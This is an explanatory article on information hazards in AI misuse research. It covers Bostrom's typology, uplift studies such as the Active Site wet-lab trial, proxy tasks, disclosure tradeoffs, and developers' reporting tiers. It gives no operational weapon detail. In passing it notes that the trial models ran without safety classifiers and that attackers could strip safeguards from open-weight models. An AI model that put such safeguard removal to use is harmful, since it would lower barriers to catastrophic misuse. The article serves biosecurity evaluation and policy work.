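# Information hazards that limit empirical research on catastrophic AI misuse

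## What information hazards are and where misuse research creates them

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Research on AI misuse often creates such hazards. To find out whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, researchers have to work out what that person would need to know, test the model on it, and judge whether the answers are right. Each step can produce material that would help a real attacker. So researchers withhold some of their work, replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones, and leave some experiments undone, and everyone else has to judge the risk from what is published. Chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse raise the same problem, but the public record is richest for biological misuse.

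### Bostrom's typology and its use in biology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave the term its standard definition and sorted the hazards into about thirty types. Most of them, such as the spoiler that ruins a film, have no bearing on weapons. A family hiding a birthday present from a curious child illustrates the types that matter for misuse research. The code to the garden shed is a data hazard, a specific piece of data that is enough by itself to cause the harm. A remark that parents tend to keep receipts is an idea hazard, because it contains no details but a determined child can work them out. A new padlock on the shed door is an attention hazard, because it shows the child where to look even though the child already knew about the shed. Bostrom uses the term enemy hazard for any case in which information strengthens someone who may wish us harm.

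Attention hazards are the least intuitive of these and cause much of the trouble. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and most of them are poor. Anyone who narrows the choice helps them, even by using only public facts, so a publication isn't necessarily safe just because its contents are already on the internet. Defensive work is especially exposed to this problem because the better defenders identify their worst weakness, the more useful their conclusions are to attackers. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to information. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

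Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it rather than keep the information secret, because the benefits of knowledge are so much larger than the harm.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, brought the idea to the life sciences, where security practice had concentrated on physical materials. They argued that information was becoming the greater concern, and that the problem was not a simple contest between openness and secrecy, because the danger of a fact depends on who might use it. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, publishing something easy to discover adds little risk, because they already know it or soon will. If there are many unskilled attackers, the same publication may help some of them do what they could not have done alone. The right amount of caution about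 AI therefore depends partly on whether it mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise, which is still debated, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Both openness and secrecy have backfired. Lewis and colleagues cite a journalist's account that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. If accurate, this would be a large-scale attention hazard. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, instead stresses what the group's deputy leader took from open biomedical literature. The planned attack never happened, so the case shows that publications can inspire an attempt but provides less evidence about whether they can make one succeed.

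The clearest case of too much caution began in 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, which kept it from attackers but also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories did receive samples, their results contradicted the claims that the sequence was new and that the antitoxins failed, so secrecy had delayed the correction of a mistake. Lewis and colleagues drew practical advice from this and two other disputes, over a modified mouse virus and over H5N1 influenza. They recommend that researchers anticipate hazards before the work starts, ask how much the information would help good and bad actors, and release it in whatever way leaves the bad ones at the greatest disadvantage.

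### Three kinds of test and the risk model they feed

Researchers test for misuse in three main ways, which the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, defined in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2024). A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically, that evaluators can use to compare models. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers who question the model freely, follow up whatever looks promising, and probe its safeguards. An uplift study measures uplift, the difference in performance between people who work with an AI system and people who work with a baseline such as internet search. Researchers typically assign participants to the two groups at random.

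Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that current practice relies too heavily on static benchmarks and red-teaming, and that uplift should be a core measure of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This benchmark result does not show how much o3 would help a novice, or how much a search engine would have helped the same novice.

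A quantitative risk model tries to turn test results into an estimate of harm. In its simplest form:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Each factor is a risk parameter, and an uplift study bears mainly on the middle one, the chance of success. If, to use invented figures, access to AI raises that chance from 1% to 3%, the risk estimate triples. But if AI also leads more people to try, the first factor rises as well, and no uplift study would detect that increase. Bengio and colleagues place the main evidence gap here, in translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates.

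### One study from question to publication

A team testing whether a chatbot helps people without biological training plan laboratory work starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. A vague threat model endangers nobody but gives little help in choosing what to test. To be useful, it has to compare routes and identify the steps where an untrained person would probably get stuck. Those details narrow the search for someone planning harm, a hazard Bostrom warned about, even if every fact in the threat model is public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which sorts evaluation details by how widely developers should share them, recommends publishing the research question and keeping the full threat model among trusted experts.

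The team then writes its test items. A question that probes for dangerous knowledge usually has to contain some of it. The answer key contains more, and a vetted list of correct answers is a clear example of a data hazard. One response is to test in layers. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists public benchmarks, private tests of dual-use skills, and a further private set for high-risk workflows. Some tests in that last set use proxies, which are harmless tasks that require similar skills.

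The team also has to bring out the model's full ability, perhaps by giving it extra tools or further training, which evaluators call elicitation. A low score after little effort is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, so readers need to know how hard the team tried. But a technique that draws out more dangerous ability may also work for people who want to misuse the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous ones could be sensitive to share. The Frontier Model Forum found experts divided on this. Its compromise is to publish rough indications of effort, such as the number of hours spent.

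A result can be hazardous even without technical detail. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that language models can enable people with limited bioscience training to perform at or above expert level. Its impact statement classes that finding as a potential "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, because it reveals that expertise is less of an obstacle than it was. The team published aggregated results without operational detail, reasoning that the biosecurity community needed early evidence. That seems right, although nobody can observe how many readers the finding encouraged to consider misuse.

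Researchers may also decide how much of a study to publish based on what it finds, a practice known as result-dependent disclosure. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum want more detail behind a claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because such a study contains less that could be misused and outsiders need to be able to check the claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond an overall risk level. This is sensible case by case, but it skews the public record, which becomes most detailed where the findings are reassuring. Withholding details also leaks information, because when a developer that normally publishes its methods suddenly stops, attentive readers can infer that it may have found something dangerous.

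Interpreting the results is the last step that can create a hazard. If participants improve at a harmless laboratory task, the result means little until someone explains which harmful step the task stands for and how closely it matches. This explanation makes the study informative about risk, but it also lets readers work back from the harmless task to the dangerous one. The Forum would keep detailed interpretations of proxy tests among trusted experts, which can leave outsiders with a precise score and only a loose idea of what it measures.

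### Weighing harm against benefit

Deciding whether to disclose something means, in principle, comparing expected harm with expected benefit. Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack and Δ*p* the amount by which publication raises its probability. Publication is worthwhile if its expected benefit, including better defences and corrected errors, exceeds Δ*p* × *L* in the same units. Δ*p* includes only the increase due to information that attackers could not already find, and Lewis and colleagues suggest that it is largest when the publication supplies the hardest missing piece of information.

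*L* may be enormous and Δ*p* tiny. For a loss of a million lives, raising the probability by one in 100,000 means ten expected deaths and raising it by one in 1,000 means a thousand, but few people can tell those probabilities apart by judgement. Under the RAND framework, researchers score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and look up the result in a grid. They do this at the proposal stage, early in the project and at its end. The result is one of four decisions: publish, publish without the sensitive methods or data, share only with selected people, or do not do the research. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that such grids can put likelihoods of 0.01% and 1% in the same box, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. They therefore advise more direct calculation for unlikely but grave events, a category that includes catastrophic misuse.

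This is also circular, since Δ*p* is often close to what the study was meant to find out. Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, but also that information clarifying the hazard is very valuable. In misuse research, these two pieces of advice conflict. A formal procedure can at least make the guess about Δ*p* explicit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee record the threat model, the plausibility and size of the harm, the possible mitigations, the level of disclosure and a date for reconsidering, and that its members sign a public log entry by name.

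A committee binds only its own institution, though, and several groups may hold the same finding. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out what follows. In one of their examples a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach. If any single player decides that the coach would rather know, the surprise is gone, whatever the others think. In general, let *N* well-meaning agents each estimate the value *V* of an action, with independent random errors, and act if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of them acts is

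*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

If an action is harmful, with a true value of *V* = −1, and agents' estimates of that value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead rises to about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. The most optimistic agent determines the outcome, even though no agent in the model is reckless or selfish.

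Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", which says that agents in this position should hold back enough to cancel the effect, for instance by deferring to a majority or by raising their own threshold for acting. In one worked case, four agents do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1 instead of above 0. Information hazards make the remedy harder to apply, because consulting the other groups may mean telling them the secret.

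Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their proposal, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom a majority would have stopped. Under the proposal, Daniel Ellsberg would probably have had to keep the Pentagon Papers to himself. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses that concession to argue against them. The model also works in reverse when any one reviewer can veto a paper, because the most pessimistic reviewer then decides. A company that requires many internal sign-offs may therefore be too secretive, while a field with many independent laboratories is too open. Still, a group can release a withheld result later but cannot recall a published one, which is some reason to worry more about the most optimistic group when the possible harm is catastrophic.

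### Three other reasons to withhold

Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards covers harm to companies as well as to the public. Debates about misuse focus on public danger, but developers have at least three other reasons to withhold information.

Developers also withhold research for reasons other than information hazards. One is to protect trade secrets, since a custom test set or training method costs money to develop and a rival could copy it. Another is to keep test questions out of training data. A model that has seen the questions may score well without having the ability, and Bengio and colleagues note that cyber benchmarks can overstate performance for this reason. This concern applies equally to a test of school arithmetic, and it doesn't justify withholding the scores. The third reason is to avoid embarrassment over a careless study, a poor result or a safeguard that failed.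 Withholding research for this reason protects only the developer, who therefore has a strong incentive to give a different reason.

In practice, the reasons for withholding information are mixed. The Frontier Model Forum cites misuse, commercial interest and attention hazards together as grounds for keeping certain training data private, and readers usually cannot tell which of these explains a gap in a published evaluation. Bostrom observed that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy. Lewis and colleagues quote a similar complaint from a commentary on the toxin dispute, which called it unethical to impede competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives."

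One way to distinguish a developer's motives for withholding material is to ask who could safely see it. A developer can share trade secrets with an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, and test questions with anyone who will not post them online. It can often share hazardous details with a few vetted experts, though the most dangerous may have to stay with the developer and the government. If the material is not among the most dangerous and the developer still will not show it to anyone under any conditions, embarrassment becomes the more likely motive.

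## Experiments that cannot be run and the harmless tasks used instead

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps people make a biological weapon would be to recruit volunteers, give half of them an AI system, ask all of them to make the weapon, and count how many in each group succeed. That experiment would be indefensible, and a crime in most countries. Researchers instead give volunteers harmless proxy tasks and try to infer how people would do at the harmful one. As far as the public record shows, nobody has results from the direct experiment, whereas an answer key that a developer withholds is still available to somebody.

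### Why nobody runs the direct experiment

A dangerous pathogen could infect the volunteers, the staff or people outside the laboratory, and any volunteer who succeeded would have learned a skill that biosecurity researchers want to keep rare. Most institutions require an ethics board to approve research on people, and it is hard to imagine a board accepting these dangers for a better risk estimate.

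The legal limits come from treaties as well as national law. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop, produce or acquire biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, imposes a similar ban on toxic chemicals. Both treaties forbid states to help anyone else do these things and require them to outlaw the banned activities at home, so the bans apply to individual scientists through national law.

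Both treaties allow protective work, so a study that aims to improve defences is not automatically illegal. But the boundary is unclear, and researchers who study AI assistance with weapons development, or who publish their findings, risk unintentionally breaking national security law or a treaty. The risk is greatest for uplift studies in a real laboratory, where participants carry out the work instead of answering questions about it. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, especially on how states use AI, so outsiders would probably not know if an official laboratory had run something closer to the direct experiment.

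The same obstacle affects research without human participants. The National Academies' workshop record *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) includes an account by James Diggans, of the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, of a security study of proteins that researchers had redesigned with AI. Reviewers disagreed widely about how dangerous the findings were, and their opinions tended to reflect their own tolerance for risk. "You really can't ground-truth a lot of these" concerns, Diggans said, because nobody can make the proteins in a laboratory to test whether they are effective weapons.

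Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested at the same workshop that government facilities could run some risky experiments under strict controls. That might work for a question about a molecule, which a few vetted specialists could study. It would work much less well for studying novice uplift, because the government would have to bring in untrained people and let them learn, and would probably classify the result. Another participant argued that if a design had a 50% chance of being worse than the most dangerous existing viruses, researchers should stop rather than test it. This rule is sensible, but it would leave researchers with the least direct evidence about the most dangerous designs.

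### Choosing a substitute

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, shows how hard it is to find a good proxy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished.

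These results are nearly as consistent with chance as with AI helping. Each group had only five people, so one person's result changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap in its favour at least as large as the one on the first attempt would appear about 26% of the time, and one at least as large as the final gap about half the time. For the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the AI group would have needed at least four more successes than the other group. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, so that everyone would experience as much of the procedure as possible. This helped show where people struggle, but it probably narrowed the difference between the groups, since whichever group struggled more would have received more help.

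Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should record in detail how and where AI helps, rather than aim for statistical significance. Some of their observations are informative. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But close observation of ten people cannot produce the numerical estimate required for a risk model.

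Their criteria for a good proxy may be the most lasting part of the work. In order of importance, they want a proxy to be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective. A resolving task is one that very few people can finish without AI, because a task that most people can do alone leaves little room for AI to improve their results. By this standard, their own task was too easy. A representative task matches what someone in the threat model would do, with the equipment they would have. A segmented task lets people attempt later parts even if they fail earlier ones, and an objective task can be scored without relying on the observer's opinion.

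A proxy task cannot be both safe and fully representative, because the most representative task would be building the weapon itself. Every proxy therefore gives up some similarity for safety, and researchers have to judge how much the lost similarity matters.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public attempt so far, a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and half from biological fields. They worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The team randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.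 The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list but no instructions, so they had to choose their own methods and materials. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

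Four people with AI and five people without it managed this. The success rates below combine the paper's main result with the task figures in Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
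| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group's success rate on the main measure was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but little evidence for or against a moderate one.

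Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test they had committed to in advance, but the 1.4 estimate is probably the best single number from the trial.

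The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and the estimated probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. The steps are not independent, which makes this evidence weaker. Someone who never starts a task also misses every later step, so a single early advantage can show up many times. Still, an advantage in getting started matters if a person has more than eight weeks. In the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and among people who attended at least 35 sessions, their success rate was significantly higher, at 80% against 63%. The team made several such comparisons and did not correct for how many it made.

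Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be useful when an experiment goes wrong.

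An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. Two of the funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues had publicly registered the trial in advance, so outsiders could at least have noticed if the results had never appeared.

### Bad advice and inexperienced hands

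Many readers took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If so, better chatbots might not help novices much, because novices would still lack the manual skill.

The DNA-assembly task seemed to support this. Participants first had to plan the assembly by choosing the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them, then join them at the bench. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task. AI therefore seemed to have solved the planning, with most failures happening at the bench.

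SecureBio and RAND examined this task more closely in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), reading participants' conversations with the models and checking the laboratory notebooks. Many of the participants the trial had counted as correct had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 participants, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, four used the right pieces with the wrong method, and only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

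This makes the practical work look easier. Twelve successes out of 56 is 21%, but twelve out of 29 is 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be as high as 41%, because the people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. People who planned well may also have been more capable in general. The finding still weakens the case that inexperience at the bench was the main barrier, since about half of those who requested materials never got far enough for their practical skill to affect the result.

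The more important finding from Rodriguez and colleagues is that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written questions much worse. Both improvements should help novices, who write many such questions. These improvements suggest that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but the size of the increase is uncertain because participants who receive a correct plan may still fail for other reasons. Only a new trial with current models would measure the combined effect.

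Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, published by SecureBio in October 2026, and argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience as a defence. They think a novice can learn basic manual techniques within weeks without supervision, whereas expert judgement, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, takes years. They draw mostly on their own laboratory experience, and people who have learned a skill can underestimate how hard it was to learn. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which requires sterile technique and judging cells by eye, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Far fewer completed the other core tasks, and for DNA assembly at least, some of the failures came from planning.

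### From the harmless task to the harmful one

Even if the estimate of 1.4 were exactly right for the harmless tasks in the trial, it would still describe paid volunteers in a well-stocked laboratory in 2025, whereas a risk model requires the figure for an attacker. Some differences between the two situations would raise that figure and others would lower it, and some affect the chance of success differently from the uplift.

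The most obvious difference is the supplied equipment. Hong and colleagues left out the work of setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, so the trial probably overstates how often a novice starting from nothing would succeed. Whether it also overstates uplift depends on how uplift is defined. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises the chance of success in the laboratory from 6% to 8.4%, and that only 10% of novices could obtain a laboratory, with or without AI. The overall chance then rises from 0.6% to 0.84%. The ratio is still 1.4, but the absolute gain falls from 2.4 percentage points to 0.24. If AI also raised the share who could obtain a laboratory from 10% to 15%, the overall ratio would be 2.1, and the trial would have understated it.

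The tasks were also easier than an attacker's would be, which made success more likely. Active Site chose a virus that cannot replicate naturally and is simpler to build than some viruses that cause disease. For safety, participants did not use the materials from one task in the next, so they never had to make a whole process work. The choice of tasks may also inflate uplift if models give better advice on common procedures, which many published guides describe, than on obscure ones.

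A process with more steps gives AI more chances to help. If AI raised the chance of success at each of ten independent steps by a relative 10%, the overall chance would be about 2.6 times as high. In a trial that tested only two or three of those steps, the effect would be too small to notice.

The missing safeguards are another reason the trial might overstate uplift. Someone using a commercial chatbot may run into refusals and filters that the participants did not face. This difference matters less for an attacker who uses a model with downloadable weights and removes its safeguards.

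Time works in the opposite direction. The participants had 156 hours and were not allowed to study the tasks at home, whereas an attacker could spend a year. More time would almost certainly help more people succeed in both groups, and people without AI might eventually catch up. If so, AI would mainly save time, which still matters if it keeps some people from giving up. Greater motivation might also help both groups. The volunteers received an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and 25 of them dropped out or missed too many sessions, which the main analysis counted as failure. A determined person might persist for longer and put more effort into learning to use AI well, but would also persist with a search engine.

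The age of the models is the difference that seems to skew the results most clearly in one direction. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended, and participants spent most of their time with older systems. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because better models, specialised biology tools and more practised users could all increase the effect. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues gives concrete reasons to expect this. The trial therefore probably understates the uplift that novices would get from current models on the *same* tasks. It is much less clear whether it understates uplift on a harmful task, because the other differences also apply there.

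The trial also covers only one kind of attacker. Luca Righetti, one of its authors, writes in an essay for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that studying whether AI helps teams of experts would be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. A suitable task for experts is also likely to be closer to dangerous work, so researchers would need stricter oversight. AI companies have run their own uplift trials, some with experts, but these mostly tested written plans.

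### Why a larger trial would not close the gap

The problem can be put in a simple formula. Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the chances of success at the proxy task without and with AI, and let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the same chances for the harmful target. A trial estimates the ratio *P*₁/*P*₀, and a risk model needs *T*₁/*T*₀. The two are related by

*T*₁/*T*₀ = *g* × *P*₁/*P*₀

where *g* is a correction factor for every difference between the proxy and the target. If *g* is 1, uplift carries over unchanged. If it is below 1 the proxy overstates uplift, and if it is above 1 the proxy understates it. To calculate *g*, someone would have to know *T*₀ and *T*₁, and the only way to measure those is the forbidden experiment.

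Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. But they can count the strokes later and check how well blood pressure predicted them. Nobody can make that check for weapons. Real attacks are too rare to provide the missing data, and how much an attacker relied on AI might never become public.

A larger trial would therefore reduce only part of the uncertainty. With enough participants, the estimate of 1.4 could become almost exact. But if *g* might plausibly lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2, a range invented for illustration, uplift on the harmful task could still be anything from about 0.7 to 2.8. AI could then do anything from reducing the chance of success to nearly tripling it.

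Larger and more frequent trials would still be worthwhile. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Righetti thinks people who can run such a study are scarcer than money; this one occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks developers use between trials are still a good guide. But according to the essay for METR, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effects in the real world.

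Researchers could also run a series of harmless tasks, each a little more similar to the target task, and see whether uplift grows or shrinks as the similarity increases. A steady trend would narrow the plausible range for *g*. This seems the most promising approach, although researchers could not safely test tasks too similar to the target and would still have to extrapolate from the closest safe one. Publishing the ranking of tasks by similarity would also be hazardous, as would publishing any explanation of what a proxy stands for.

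Expert judgement is the remaining source of evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the Active Site results were known. The median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but 6.6% and 5.2% did. The virologists, who had the most relevant laboratory knowledge, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

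Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results. When respondents imagined a future trial with a fivefold uplift, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

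That is a guess about *g* and many other things, such as how many people would try. It is better than assuming that laboratory uplift carries over unchanged, but the same people had just misjudged the harmless version of the question, where a trial could correct them. Their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together in the second survey, but by then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some of the agreement may have come from copying.

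## What AI developers withhold from published evaluations

Active Site published its trial in detail, but most evidence about what current AI models could contribute to a weapon comes from tests that developers run on their own models before release. Developers describe these tests in a model report, the public document that accompanies a new model, and they choose what to include. Several groups have proposed rules for that choice. The proposals differ most over who decides what to include and whether outsiders ever learn of the decision.

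### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The rules closest to industry practice are the Frontier Model Forum's, which are based on discussions with its member companies and experts in the field. The rules sort the details of a biological safety test into three tiers. Anyone can read the public tier. The middle tier is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, known researchers, other developers and important suppliers. The private tier is for whoever has to guard against the model's risks, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency.

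| Tier | What belongs there († = the tier can change with the results) |
|---|---|
| Public | Research question; scientific field; outline of the method; background of human participants; models tested†; example tasks†; method of analysis†; main findings†; full methods for public benchmarks; full results for public benchmarks; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Full threat model†; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results†; elicitation techniques† |
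| Private | Specific weaknesses of a model†; training data; private test sets |

By default, a detail goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard. A developer that published everything in the public tier would still show one example question from a benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. It would also report the model's accuracy, an overall risk level before and after safeguards, and the performance of any human participants. Readers could then see roughly what a test measured and how well the model did, but not in any detail why the developer thinks the test represents a real danger.

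The Forum would let a developer tell more people about a specific weakness after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Until then, the developer could warn trusted networks that a weakness exists without naming the model or the method.

Eight of the 18 items are marked with a dagger, including four in the public tier. Under the footnotes, a developer may also describe two more items vaguely after an alarming result: the specific branch of biology and the participants' background. Even a high-level finding could be too sensitive to publish if it confirmed a new kind of threat. But outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has followed the rules, because only someone who has seen the result can judge whether an exception applied.

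The footnotes also record disagreements, the main one over elicitation techniques. Many experts wanted these in the public tier, but the Forum put them in the middle one because it could not find enough agreement on publishing them. Settling disputes this way favours secrecy, since a group of objectors can keep a detail from the public even when many of their colleagues would release it. The Forum is more flexible about private test sets, which evaluators at different companies may exchange through trusted networks, including the Forum itself. In another footnote, it lets developers announce that they have kept certain material, such as virology, out of a model's training data.

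### Who makes the decision

The Forum's tiers do not require a developer to appoint anyone to make these decisions or to keep a record of what it withholds. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, the RAND paper that scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, sets out a much more detailed procedure. The lead researcher completes a ten-question form while writing the proposal and a 16-question form within eight weeks of starting work, then goes through both again before publication. RAND expects the first form to take less than half an hour and the second about an hour. The questions cover both dangers and benefits, including unrelated benefits that would be lost if the information stayed secret. In RAND's example, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence may go ahead, but the team should publish it without the methods or sensitive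 data.

Senior managers at the RAND centre that runs the process make the final decision. In difficult cases they can convene a review board with outside members, but the board only advises. RAND recommends that institutions keep an internal log and consider publishing anonymised cases or overall statistics.

On RAND's form, the lead researcher first states whether the project is likely to create an information hazard, and can skip the rest of the form if the answer is no. This spares harmless projects some paperwork, but it relies on the judgement of someone who usually wants to publish. RAND designed its forms for a research centre that doesn't sell AI models. At an AI company, managers might instead prefer to withhold an embarrassing result, and an internal process would do little to stop them.

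In the July 2026 proposal *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University worries that an exception for hazardous information could become a cover for "selective opacity". The proposal would require a committee to approve each restriction, with members including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert in the subject. Where the knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team in place of the external expert, but it still needs a named external reviewer if it claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. If that claim will help justify releasing a model, the committee must be a standing body that keeps minutes.

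The committee then signs a public log entry that includes the kinds of material withheld. A restriction can mean redacting the material, showing it only to vetted people or releasing it later. Anyone who thinks a restriction is too broad, or that the committee was too close to the study, can challenge the decision. A second committee, at least half of whose members must be new, then reviews the case. Navaie compares this to how drug companies keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects.

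A public log would solve a problem that the Forum and RAND leave open. When a model report contains nothing about elicitation, readers cannot tell whether the developer thought the details hazardous, forgot to include them or put little effort into elicitation. A log entry would let readers distinguish the first explanation from the other two. An unusual entry might attract attention, but a developer could reduce this by logging every restriction, including routine ones. The appeals process looks weaker, because challengers would have to argue against a threat model they cannot read. Navaie has so far tested only the code's scoring system, on eight published papers. The code would be much harder to apply at a company rushing to finish a model report before a launch.

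### What three model reports left out

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist for reporting ChemBio benchmarks, based on what readers need to know. These benchmarks test a model's knowledge or skill in the chemistry and biology relevant to misuse. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups, and the researchers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

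| Group | Examples of what a report should contain |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test relates to; scores that would rule it in or out; one example question and answer |
| Construction and marking | Number of questions; answer format; how the test makers wrote and checked the marking criteria |
| Elicitation | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; techniques used |
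| Performance | Average or best score; uncertainty; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Scores of human experts, and who those experts were |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion; results that would have changed it; time between results and release; disagreements |

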